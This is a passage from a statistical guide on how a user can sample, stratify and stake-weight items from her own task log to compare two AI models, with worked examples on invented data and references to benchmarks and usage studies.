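Suppose her 40 items turn out to be 17 lookups, 12 writing tasks, 6 code changes and 5 decisions, of which model A passes 16, 11, 4 and 3. The plain average is 34 out of 40, or 85%. The corrected score is

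$$0.50 \times \tfrac{16}{17} + 0.30 \times \tfrac{11}{12} + 0.15 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{3}{5} = 87.6\%.$$

The correction removes the effect of having too many decisions, but with so few items it doesn't make the score more precise on average. By the usual approximation, A's standard error is still 5.0 points, because the uneven numbers of each type add about as much error as the correction removes. With 200 items, the correction would give most of the benefit of drawing by type. If the sample has no decisions, she can correct for them only by merging them with another type and hoping that the models do equally well on both.

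Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to use the judge's scores twice, first to form strata and then to adjust the estimate. With ten strata per group, even the best possible linear adjustment, which they could find only because they had all the human grades, reduced the squared error by just 1% to 5%. Without strata, the same kind of adjustment reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference data. Most of the information in the scores was useful only once, and it didn't matter much whether it was used in the draw or the calculation. For a user, this means that labelling the log before the draw is best, labelling it afterwards is a fallback, and a further correction by the same types adds very little.

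### Why proportional numbers are a good default

In principle, she could get a more precise estimate by drawing more items from the types where results vary most. The most precise allocation, known as *Neyman allocation*, gives each type a number of items proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. For model A, that would be about 14 lookups, 13 writing tasks, 10 code changes and 3 decisions. The standard error would fall from 4.7 points to 4.4. But she would need to know A's success rates, which the test is meant to measure. The best allocation for B would also differ. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional allocation for the same reason, since estimating how much each stratum varies would take many graded cases.

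Guessing the variation within each stratum can make the estimate worse. Liu and colleagues used the automatic judges' confidence to set how many answers to draw from each stratum. Across the 19 systems in their evidence dataset, the effect on squared error ranged from a halving to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top stratum as almost certainly good, so the method drew only 5 of them instead of 25. People rejected 23% of the answers in that stratum. A user who draws only two lookups because she is sure that models always get lookups right takes the same risk.

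More precise scores also didn't always lead to better choices. The confidence-based numbers gave more precise scores than proportional numbers for 13 of the 19 systems, but they identified the best system in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional numbers. A user choosing a model cares more about finding the best one than about getting precise scores.

She should also write down the task types and the number of items to draw from each before she grades anything. If she grades ten items, notices that the models differ on the code changes, draws more of those, and averages everything together, the first results influence their own weight in the final average. Liu and colleagues tried a formal version of this, using the results of a first batch to decide how many items to draw from each stratum in the second. When they averaged both batches together, the scores were off by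 up to 1.8 percentage points even over many repetitions, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

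## Weighting items by frequency and stakes

A sample drawn in proportion to use gives the frequency score. To estimate the stake-weighted score, the user has to weight some items more than others. The right weight comes from the definition of expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose success on a task is worth $V$ to the user, failure costs her $L$, and a model succeeds with probability $q$. The expected utility of giving the task to that model is

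$$qV - (1-q)L = (V+L)\,q - L.$$

The final $L$ is the same whichever model she uses, so it cancels when she compares two models on the same tasks. That leaves $(V+L)q$, so the stakes of a task are $V+L$, the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. A code change that saves her 20 minutes when it works and wastes 10 when it fails has stakes of 30 minutes. A change that saves 30 minutes when it works and wastes none when it fails has the same stakes. If a lookup has stakes of 3 minutes, each code change has the stakes of 10 lookups, which is the figure used for the example user.

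Writing $s_i$ for the stakes of task $i$, the stake-weighted score of model $m$ is

$$S(m) = \frac{\sum_i s_i \, q_i(m)}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Dividing by the total stakes puts the score on a scale from 0 to 100%. It doesn't affect the ranking, because the total is the same for every model.

| Task type (invented data) | Tasks × stakes | Share of total stakes | Stakes × A's successes | Stakes × B's successes |
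|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 500 × 1 = 500 | 8.5% | 480 | 450 |
| Writing tasks | 300 × 3 = 900 | 15.3% | 810 | 792 |
| Code changes | 150 × 10 = 1,500 | 25.4% | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| Decisions | 50 × 60 = 3,000 | 50.8% | 1,800 | 2,250 |
| **Total** | 5,900 | | 4,140 | 4,692 |
| **Stake-weighted score** | | | **70.2%** | **79.5%** |

Model A is about a point ahead when items are weighted by frequency alone, but model B is more than nine points ahead when they are weighted by stakes as well. That difference is equivalent to 552 lookups over the 90 days, or about 28 hours at 3 minutes each. She could use A for lookups and writing and B for everything else, but that would raise the score only to 80.3%, so she may not want to keep two subscriptions.

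The score ranks the two models but doesn't show whether either is worth using. Using a model beats leaving the task undone only if $q$ is greater than $L/(V+L)$. Suppose a good decision gains her the value of 20 lookups and a bad one loses her the value of 40. The break-even success rate is then 67%, so model B, at 75%, is worth consulting about decisions, while A, at 60%, does her more harm than good.

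Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) applies the same principle to programs that sort cases into classes. Given the costs of right and wrong predictions, the program should choose the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable.

### Partial successes and different kinds of failure

The derivation assumes that each task either succeeds or fails. Partial credit also works if it is linear in utility, meaning that a result graded 0.5 is halfway in value between failure and success. Grading by the share of steps completed often doesn't meet this condition. A program that passes half its tests may be useless, while a letter with one clumsy sentence is worth nearly as much as a perfect one. The user should therefore grade by what the result is worth to her.

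If a model declines to answer a question about a decision, the user is roughly where she started, at a utility of 0. On a scale that runs from −40 for a wrong answer to 20 for a right one, 0 is two thirds of the way up, so the refusal should score about 0.67 and a wrong answer 0. Counting a refusal as an ordinary failure is simpler, and it does little harm when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, it would penalize a model for useful caution.

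*SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of work tasks for AI agents, measures how much of a task an agent completed and subtracts a penalty for risk, with a floor at zero. Its ranking uses a stricter measure, under which a task passes only if it is complete and has no penalty. Under either measure, an agent that delivered nothing and one that did serious damage can both get zero, so neither measure suits a user who would much rather have no result than serious damage.

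### When one model's errors are harder to notice

The $L$ terms cancel only if a failure does the same harm whichever model makes it. This condition can be false even when the models make the same kinds of mistake, because an error that the user catches does her much less harm than one she acts on.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on the user's own device. It compares the model's confident right answers with its confident wrong ones on fifteen surface features that a user can see, and finds the two groups statistically equivalent. The model's errors were also harder to detect from these features than those of any other model in the comparison. The audit did not measure how often real people were fooled, and a user who knows the subject can notice a mistake from its content. Still, it is good evidence that models differ in how visible their errors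 are.

Suppose the example user loses nothing when she catches a bad answer about a decision and 80 lookups when she misses it. If she catches half of each model's errors, she loses 40 per error on average, and B is ahead by 552 over the whole stream, as before. If she instead catches 80% of A's errors but only 20% of B's, she loses an average of 16 per error with A and 64 with B. The expected utility of a decision is then $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 16 = 5.6$ with A and $0.75 \times 20 - 0.25 \times 64 = -1$ with B. A is now ahead by 228 over the whole stream, although the stake-weighted score still favours B.

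To allow for this, she can set two utilities in advance for each type of task, one for an error she catches and one for an error she misses. When she tests the models, she reads each answer as she normally would and notes whether she would act on it. She checks whether the answer is right only afterward, because a mistake will look obvious once she knows it is there. She then averages the utilities instead of successes and failures. This extra work is probably worth it only for the types with the highest stakes.

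### Whether weighting changes rankings in practice

Weights can reverse the order of two models only if each is better at some type of task.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did find a reversal in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, where they tested five models on 100 long office tasks, such as preparing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. They scored each model three times, weighting tasks equally, then by how long they took a person, and then by an estimated market price.

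| Model | Unweighted score | Weighted by labour time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | **17.91** | 30.13 | 93.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | **34.73** | **106.50** |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 | 95.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 | 79.33 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 | 76.97 |

GLM-5.2 has the best unweighted score, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads by about 15% when tasks are weighted by labour time and 14% when they are weighted by price. GLM-5.2's unweighted lead was only 0.4 points on 100 tasks, which could easily have been chance, so the change of leader matters less than it seems to. MiniMax M3's rank depends on whether stakes are measured in hours or in money. It comes third when tasks are weighted by labour time, but last when they are weighted by price or not weighted at all.

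An earlier benchmark, SWE-Lancer, used real payments. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI collected over 1,400 freelance programming tasks that had paid more than $1 million in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of those that involved choosing between proposals, which would have earned it about $403,000. One task could pay up to $32,000, as much as 320 tasks at $100 each.

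Prices and hours estimate the value of the finished work, $V$, but leave out the other part of the stakes, the loss from a wrong result, $L$. This loss may be small for a spreadsheet that someone will check anyway, but it may be nearly all of the stakes for a question about two medicines, where the market price of an answer is close to nothing.

Weighting doesn't always change the results much. Wan and colleagues compared results on 500 random user queries with results across their 143 work activities, weighted equally. The general trends were similar, but the gaps between models widened, so gpt-oss-120B went from a tie for first place to a clear lead. They also made synthetic benchmarks for 40 work activities. Activities that involve advising or instructing people tended to separate the models most, and record keeping least. If the same is true of the models a user is comparing, items about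 her decisions matter both because the stakes are high and because the models differ more on them.

### Dividing stakes by inclusion probability

So far the scores have used all 1,000 tasks. With a sample, each item also has to stand for the tasks that the user didn't draw. If a task had an inclusion probability of $\pi_i$, it represents $1/\pi_i$ tasks, so its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}.$$

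She multiplies each item's result by its weight, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the weights. Dividing by the inclusion probability is the standard way to correct for unequal chances of selection, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) credits it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It works because a task with a 2% chance of selection appears in one sample in 50 on average and counts 50 times when it does, so it counts once per sample on average.

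The next table shows the rule applied to three ways of drawing 40 items. Each cell gives the number of items of that type, followed by the weight of each item.

| How she draws (invented data) | Lookups | Writing tasks | Code changes | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 20, weight 25 | 12, weight 75 | 6, weight 250 | 2, weight 1,500 |
| Equal numbers per type | 10, weight 50 | 10, weight 90 | 10, weight 150 | 10, weight 300 |
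| In proportion to stakes | 3.4, weight 147.5 | 6.1, weight 147.5 | 10.2, weight 147.5 | 20.3, weight 147.5 |

In a random draw from the log, every task has the same chance of being included, so she can weight the items by stakes alone. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 25 and 1,500 are equivalent to 1 and 60. If she draws equal numbers of each type, an item's weight is proportional to the number of tasks of that type times their stakes. If she draws tasks with probability proportional to their stakes, the stakes cancel and she needs no weights. The fractions in the bottom row are averages over many such draws. All three methods give A 70.2% and B 79.5% on average.

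The same items can also provide a frequency score. For that, she weights each item by $1/\pi_i$ and leaves out the stakes.

Stakes also vary within a type. Suppose that 40 of the 50 decisions have stakes of 15 lookups and the other 10 have stakes of 240, so the average is still 60, and that model A succeeds on 27 of the smaller decisions and 3 of the larger ones. Its success rate is still 60% when all decisions count equally, but it is only 37.5% when each decision is weighted by its stakes. A's overall score falls from 70.2% to 58.7%. If the user can tell her large decisions from her small ones, she should weight each drawn item by its own stakes or split the type in two before the draw.

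### Counting stakes twice

The most common mistake is probably weighting by stakes when the sample already contains extra high-stakes tasks. The example user's list from memory had 20 decisions among 49 items. If she weights those items by stakes, decisions carry 87% of the weight instead of 51%. A's score falls to 62% and B's to 76%, although the true figures are 70.2% and 79.5%. She can't correct this because she doesn't know the inclusion probabilities.

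She can make the same mistake with a properly drawn sample. If she draws ten items of each type and then weights them by stakes alone, A gets 63% and B gets 76%. Here the mistake is easy to fix, since she knows she drew 10 of 500 lookups and 10 of 50 decisions.

Software testers face the same risk. In Musa's StickyMinds article, testers run operations mainly in proportion to use but adjust the frequencies for critical operations. A tester who then also counted failures of those operations as more serious, without correcting for the extra runs, would count their criticality twice.

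### What the weights cost in precision

In a proportional draw of 40 items, the two decisions together carry half the total weight, so passing one more of them raises a model's score by 25 points. The other 38 items can do little to make the score more stable.

Statisticians describe this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would be as precise as the weighted ones. If every item's result varies by about the same amount, it is

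$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Her 40 items are 20 lookups with a weight of 1 each, 12 writing tasks with a weight of 3, 6 code changes with a weight of 10 and 2 decisions with a weight of 60. The weights sum to 236 and their squares to 7,928. The effective sample size is $236^2/7{,}928$, or about 7, so setting up and grading all 40 items gives her only about as much precision as 7 equally weighted items would.

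To find the standard error, she uses the formula for a stratified sample with each type's share of the total stakes, $\omega_h$, in place of its share of the tasks:

$$\sqrt{\sum_h \omega_h^2 \, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

For model A this gives a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for the frequency score from the same items. The two decisions account for 93% of the variance (the square of the standard error). Such a sample can't distinguish a score of 70% from one of 80%.

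### Dividing the items among the types

Drawing more items from the types that contribute most to the error reduces it. Neyman allocation does this, with each type's share of the stakes replacing its share of the stream.

The rule follows from asking when she can no longer gain by moving an item from one type to another. A type contributes $\omega_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h$ to the variance, where $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is the spread. Adding one more item reduces that by roughly $\omega_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. If the reduction is larger for decisions than for lookups, she should take an item away from the lookups and add a decision. The best split is the one where the reduction is equal for every type, so that $\omega_h\sigma_h/n_h$ is the same throughout. Therefore

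$$n_h = n \, \frac{\omega_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j \omega_j\sigma_j}.$$

For model A, the products $\omega_h\sigma_h$ are 0.017 for lookups, 0.046 for writing, 0.117 for code and 0.249 for decisions. Dividing 40 items in proportion to these products gives 1.6, 4.3, 10.9 and 23.3, which round to 2, 4, 11 and 23. The standard error drops from 18 points to 7. A proportional sample would need nearly 300 items to do as well.

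The table compares four ways of dividing the 40 items. The first column gives the number of lookups, writing tasks, code changes and decisions, in that order.

| Items per type (invented data) | Effective sample size for stakes | Standard error of A's stake-weighted score | Standard error of A's frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 6, 2 (proportional to use) | 7 | 18.3 points | 4.7 points |
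| 10, 10, 10, 10 (equal) | 28 | 8.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 4, 6, 10, 20 (proportional to stakes) | 40 | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| 2, 4, 11, 23 (Neyman) | 38 | 6.8 points | 8.5 points |

The third row should reassure a user who doesn't know the models' success rates. Neyman's rule depends on the rates, but simply dividing the items in proportion to total stakes is almost as good. The spread of pass-or-fail results is between 0.2 and 0.5 for all of A's types, while the stakes per task run from 1 to 60, so the stakes determine most of the split. The best allocation for model B is also close, at 3, 5, 10 and 22. (The last row has a smaller effective sample size than the third but a smaller standard error, because the effective sample size ignores the fact that A's lookups vary less than its decisions.)

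Equal numbers are a good compromise if she wants both scores. They barely increase the error in the frequency score and halve the error in the stake-weighted one.

The correction for a finite list is also worth including, because she has tested 23 of only 50 decisions. It lowers the standard error from 6.8 points to 5.7. But the correction applies only to the score for the past 90 days. To predict how the models will do on decisions she hasn't faced yet, she should keep the 6.8-point figure.

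### Guarding against a wrong guess

When nobody knows how much results vary within each type, it is reasonable to start by assuming that they vary equally in all of them. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) calls this the conservative strategy, and for a plain average it gives proportional allocation. *TS-Neyman* instead updates its estimates of the spread as results come in, but 40 items provide little data for those estimates.

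A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum number of items per type. Liu and colleagues required at least two items per stratum in their study of people grading model answers. A single item gives no information about how much results vary within its type.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) softened the rule itself in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They ran a smaller model ten times on each question and used the agreement among its answers to guess how much the larger model's results would vary. They added 0.75 to each guessed spread before allocating the items. Since the spread of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.5, a question in the most variable stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be drawn as one in the least variable. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with a simple random draw. Their questions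 had definite right answers, so agreement among a smaller model's answers may be a worse guide for tasks like writing letters or giving advice.

They also found that weights on individual items can backfire. An earlier method set each question's probability of selection by how uncertain a model seemed about it, then divided the question's result by that probability. Adapted to free-form answers, it did no better than a simple random draw. When a question was unlikely to be selected but turned out to be uncertain, its weight was so large that it dominated the estimate.

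Stakes can cause the same problem if the labelling model mistakes 20 of the user's decisions for lookups. Suppose she draws two items from the 520 supposed lookups, so each represents 260 tasks. If one is the question about taking two pills together and she gives it its proper stakes of 60, its weight is 15,600, which is 78% of her score. If she instead treats it as a lookup, A's score is too high by 2.5 points on average, at 72.7%. The small bias is the lesser problem, but she can avoid the choice by searching the lookups for questions about health, money and law before she draws the sample.

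### Rare tasks with enormous stakes

Suppose the user's stream also contained two tasks, a visa application and a contract for buying a flat, each with as much at stake as 3,000 lookups. Together they would account for half of her total stakes. A random draw of 40 items would miss both 92% of the time, and the score would then describe only the other half.

Dividing the items in proportion to stakes doesn't work either, because it assigns 20 of the 40 items to a type with only two tasks. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* notes the same difficulty with groups of translations whose scores vary widely. Instead, she tests both tasks of that type, so each has an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight equal to its stakes. She then divides the other 38 items among the remaining types as before.

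This weighting gives the right score for the last 90 days, but half of that score depends on two results. A model that passes one instead of both loses 25 points, and neither result is much evidence of how it would handle the next visa application. Adding up stakes also assumes that two losses are twice as bad as one, which isn't true of a loss she couldn't recover from.

She may therefore do better to leave such tasks out of the average and make them a separate requirement. For example, she could collect ten visa questions with known answers and reject any model that gets one seriously wrong. This test is much better at ruling models out than at clearing them. A model that passes all ten could still have a failure rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and even after 30 passes out of 30 the rate could be as high as about 10%.

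If that is too much risk, no personal test set will be enough, and she should have a lawyer check the result whichever model she uses. The check lowers the stakes because a mistake by the model then only takes up the lawyer's time to correct. The task can then go back into the ordinary average with a much smaller weight.

### Putting numbers on stakes

Stakes must be on a *ratio scale*, where 0 means nothing depends on the task and 60 means sixty times as much depends on it as on a task scored 1. Ratings from 1 to 5 aren't on such a scale. If the user rated her lookups 1, writing 2, code 3 and decisions 5, and used those ratings as the stakes, decisions would carry 14% of the total weight instead of 51%. A would score 82.5% and B 84.8%, which understates B's lead.

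Time is often the easiest measure of stakes. She can estimate how many minutes a good answer saves her and how many she would spend finding and repairing the damage from a bad one, then add the two. When the damage isn't mainly lost time, she can estimate how much she would pay to have the task done well instead of badly.

She can also compare errors directly by asking how many wrong lookups she would accept to avoid one wrong decision. Comparing other pairs of errors is a useful check. If a decision is worth 60 lookups and a code change is worth 10, a decision should be worth six code changes. If her instinctive answer is 20, that implies a decision is worth 200 lookups, and she has to reconsider. If she can't decide between 60 and 200, their geometric mean, about 110, is a sensible middle value for a ratio.

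Many wrong answers do no harm, so $L$ should be the average loss per wrong answer. If one wrong answer in a hundred about a type of decision leads to a loss of 4,000 lookups and the other 99 cause no loss, $L$ is 40.

Zhou and colleagues show one way to estimate stakes with help from others. At least two people did each office task without a language model, and the researchers averaged the two shortest valid times. About 20% of the tasks came with a price from someone who had outsourced similar work. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price. If the gap between the highest estimate and the middle one was at least twice the gap between the middle and the lowest, the researchers dropped the highest, and they did the same in reverse for the lowest. Estimates of $30, $40 and $90 would leave $30 and $40, which average $35. This rule makes sense for the price of a spreadsheet, but a user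 should be careful about using it to estimate harm, because the person with the highest figure may be the only one who thought of the worst case.

Other people can also know more than the example user about the consequences of an error. For professional exams, Measurement Research Associates' *Practice Analysis Issues and Methods* (2009) suggests that practitioners may be the best judges of how often they do a task, while some research indicates that experts should judge how critical it is. The example user gets her frequencies from the log. She could ask a pharmacist or an accountant about the dangers of a wrong answer on medicines or tax, though only she can decide how much the outcome matters to her.

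She should write down each item's stakes before she sees any model's output. Otherwise, if the model she likes gets a tenancy question wrong, she may decide the question wasn't very important. For the same reason, she should base the stakes on what she knew when she asked, even if a bad answer happened to do no damage.

### How accurate the stakes have to be

Rough estimates are often enough, and she can check this by finding the stakes at which the two models would tie. Let $c$ be the stakes of a code change and $s$ those of a decision, and leave the stakes of lookups and writing at 1 and 3. A is ahead by $500 \times 0.06 \times 1 = 30$ on lookups and by $300 \times 0.02 \times 3 = 18$ on writing. B is ahead by $150 \times 0.10 \times c$ on code and by $50 \times 0.15 \times s$ on decisions. They tie when

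$$15c + 7.5s = 48.$$

With her estimates of 10 and 60, the left side is 600, so both figures could be 12 times too high and B would still win. If a code change mattered no more than a lookup, B would win as long as a decision was worth more than 4.4 lookups. If she has instead underestimated the stakes of writing tasks, each would have to be worth about 95 lookups, rather than 3, for A to match B. She therefore doesn't need to settle whether a decision is worth 50 lookups or 80.

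This calculation uses the true success rates, which she has to estimate from her sample. With 40 items divided by Neyman's rule, the gap between the models is 9.4 points, and its standard error is about 9.3 points if the models' errors are independent, or less if they tend to fail the same items. Chance error is more likely to make her choose the wrong model than a moderately wrong estimate of the stakes is.

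### Adding frequency and criticality

Designers of professional exams have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since an exam should cover both common tasks and dangerous ones. In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) examined how the American Board of Family Medicine divides its certification exam among 16 subject areas. They took the frequency of each diagnosis from a 2012 national survey of visits to doctors. A panel of experts rated on a four-level scale how critical it was to diagnose and treat each condition correctly, and the researchers used a statistical model to convert these ratings to an equal-interval scale.

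O'Neill and colleagues combined the two measures in seven ways. Two used frequency or criticality alone, and the five in between were sums, such as three times frequency plus criticality. They then compared each resulting division of the exam with the existing one. The correlation was 0.90 for frequency alone and fell to 0.50 for criticality alone. The 0.90 is unsurprising, because the board had based its existing plan on an earlier edition of the same survey. Using frequency alone led to a fairly different exam from using criticality alone, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two.

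They concluded that data can't determine which mix is right, and called the choice a "policy decision". This is reasonable for an exam that has to define what a competent doctor should know. A user who wants to maximise expected utility has less freedom. She has to judge how much success is worth and how bad failure would be, but once she has, the weights are fixed at frequency multiplied by stakes.

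The table shows what share of the total weight each of her task types would get under the two methods. For the sum, she scales frequency and stakes so that each adds up to 1, then combines them in equal parts.

| Method (invented data) | Lookups | Writing tasks | Code changes | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of frequency and stakes | 25.7% | 17.0% | 14.3% | 43.0% |
| Product of frequency and stakes | 8.5% | 15.3% | 25.4% | 50.8% |

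The sum triples the weight of lookups because they are common, even though little depends on them. Its weights also change when she only relabels her tasks. If she split decisions into money, health and law, each with stakes of 60, their combined share would rise from 43% to 49% under the sum and stay at 50.8% under the product. If she added a type of task that has the same stakes as a decision but that she never gives to a model, such as filing a tax return, it would get 22% of the weight under the sum and none under the product.

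## Tasks the log misses and workloads that change

Even a perfectly drawn and weighted sample describes only what the user asked of the models she had at the time. She kept some tasks away from those models, and her mix of tasks may have changed since. A better model could also lead her to ask for things she has never tried.

### Tasks people keep from the model

People tend not to give a model a task they expect it to fail. ezyang reports usually asking one-shot questions, which a single reply should settle, only when the model can answer them. A log kept by someone like that underrepresents the tasks the model would fail. If model A succeeds on 88.5% of the example user's tasks, that rate is partly due to her knowing what to ask.

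The best evidence that people sort tasks this way comes from a trial with the opposite problem, which missed some tasks that people wanted to do with AI. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, set out to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. The trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

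A developer from METR's earlier trial gives a similar account in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, and large, open-ended projects that were hard to define.

Developers in METR's trial withheld tasks that they expected AI to do well, so METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. Scores from a user's log are probably too high, because the log lacks tasks that she expects a model to do badly. We can't estimate from the trial how many tasks her log lacks, since 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers choosier.

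People may also learn what to ask, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when the comparison was limited to the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 points after further adjustments, so one or two points may come from longer-standing users bringing tasks that suit Claude. But Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before six months.

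### Adding the withheld tasks

The user can find some of these tasks by noting, for two weeks, everything she would have given to a model if she had trusted it to do the job. A task she enjoys doing herself doesn't count, because she wouldn't give it to a better model either. She should write each prompt and estimate the stakes straight away, and save the files. If she then does the task by hand, she can grade the models against her own work.

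Suppose she notes seven of these tasks, such as reconciling a year of bank statements. Two weeks is 14 of the 90 days, so each noted task represents 90/14, or about 6.4, tasks, and the seven represent 45. She puts them in their own stratum and tests all seven. Suppose also that their stakes average 20 lookups, and that model A would succeed on 30% of such tasks and model B on 60%.

| Score (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
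|---|---|---|
| Frequency score, logged tasks only | 88.5% | 87.2% |
| Frequency score with 45 withheld tasks | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Stake-weighted score, logged tasks only | 70.2% | 79.5% |
| Stake-weighted score with 45 withheld tasks | 64.9% | 76.9% |

The withheld tasks are only 4% of the enlarged stream, but they eliminate A's lead in the frequency score. The estimate of 45 is very rough, because a count of seven in two weeks is consistent with anything from 18 to 93 over the 90 days (at 95% confidence, if such tasks come up independently). At 18, A would still be ahead by about 0.8 points, and at 93, B would be ahead by 1.3. The stake-weighted score favours B throughout that range. She could improve the estimate by counting for another two weeks later in the year.

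The stake-weighted score assumes that she would give these tasks to whichever model she chose, but she could keep doing them herself. Suppose that, compared with doing a withheld task by hand, a model's success is worth 12 lookups more and its failure 8 lookups less. Giving a task to B then has an expected value of $0.6 \times 12 - 0.4 \times 8 = 4$, while giving it to A has an expected value of −2, so with A she would keep the task. B's real advantage is therefore 4 per task, or 180 over the 45 tasks. The weighted score puts it at 6 per task, or 270, because it includes the expected loss of 2 per task from using A, which she would avoid by doing the tasks herself.

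### How much people's use changes

The mix of messages sent to ChatGPT has changed quickly. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that the share related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. The number of work messages more than tripled, but the number of other messages increased eightfold. The share fell mainly because of changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, not because of new users arriving. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the work share kept falling until at least December 2025.

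A typical person's use may have changed less than this. The work share within a sign-up group can fall when people who use ChatGPT for personal matters send more messages, even if nobody changes what they ask about. Some work has probably also moved to other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series, excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A user could make the same mistake with her own records. If she moves her code changes from a chatbot to a coding agent and exports only the chatbot's history, she will appear to have stopped programming.

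One person's mix of topics can also change over time. In the 300 histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the Shannon diversity of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. This measure goes up when a person covers more topics or divides their conversations more evenly among them. If they used natural logarithms, the rise is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. Programming and job searches each had about half the share of conversations under GPT-4o that they had under the older GPT-3.5, while the share for health rose by 33% and the share for role play by 186%.

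The rise in diversity may be partly an artefact of heavier use, because people tend to use ChatGPT more over time, and someone who has three conversations in a month can't cover more than three topics. The study also covered only regular users, so it left out anyone who tried ChatGPT and gave up. But Cheng and colleagues also found a change within individual histories. Their 52 participants increasingly asked models to make personal judgements for them.

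OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can't fall, and it would rise even if their habits stayed the same.

These studies give the example user reason to expect her mix of tasks to change, but not in any particular direction. A new job could increase the share of her tasks that are for work while that share falls among other users. She can see how her own mix is changing by counting the tasks of each type in the first and second halves of her log.

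### Choosing a window

She has to decide how far back the sampling frame should go. If she uses only the last 30 days, her tasks will be current, and at her usual rate there will be about 333, more than enough for a sample of 40. But only about 17 will be decisions, and the allocation that makes the stake-weighted score most precise includes 23.

A short window can also miss a whole season. In Karnam and colleagues' data, questions about finance included tax calculations, which many people do once a year. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to students being on winter break. (An influx of casual users also contributed.)

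Suppose the example user asks 20 questions about her tax return every spring, each with stakes of 60, on top of her usual tasks. These questions account for 17% of the total stakes in the 90 days that include them, none in the rest of the year, and about 5% over the full year. A test set built from a single season will therefore give them either more than three times their proper weight or no weight.

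A 12-month window includes seasonal tasks in the right proportion, but its tasks are six months old on average. Many of them may come from a job she has left or a project she has finished. A reasonable compromise is to use the last 90 days for most types of task and a full year for the seasonal ones. The tax questions then form their own stratum, and a quarter of their yearly count is used as their frequency in an average 90 days.

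### Giving older items less weight

If the user has been adding items to her test set for a year, she can keep the old ones and count them for less. Suppose she has drawn five items a month, 60 in all, and halves an item's weight for every three months of age. A batch that is $k$ months older than the newest one has a weight of

$$w_k = 2^{-k/3}.$$

The most recent quarter then carries 53% of the total weight, the one before it 27%, and the two before that 13% and 7%.

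Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, as they did with stakes. The weights of the 12 batches sum to 4.54 and their squares sum to 2.69, so the batches are equivalent to $4.54^2/2.69 \approx 7.7$ equally weighted batches. Her 60 items therefore have an effective sample size of about 38.

If she is starting from a full year's log, she can avoid this loss by drawing more items from recent months in the first place. Dividing 60 items among the four quarters as 32, 16, 8 and 4, starting with the latest, gives each quarter the same share as before. The items then need no age weights, and all 60 count in full. (This assumes that she asks about the same number of tasks each quarter.)

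The table compares three ways of using the monthly batches. It assumes that changes in her workload have been moving model A's frequency score steadily by half a point a month. The last column combines both kinds of error by adding their squares and taking the square root.

| Items used (invented data) | Effective sample size | Average age | Standard error | Bias from old items | Combined error |
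|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 months, equal weights | 15 | 1.5 months | 8.2 points | 0.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 12 months, equal weights | 60 | 6 months | 4.1 points | 3.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 12 months, halving every 3 | 38 | 3.5 months | 5.2 points | 1.8 points | 5.4 points |

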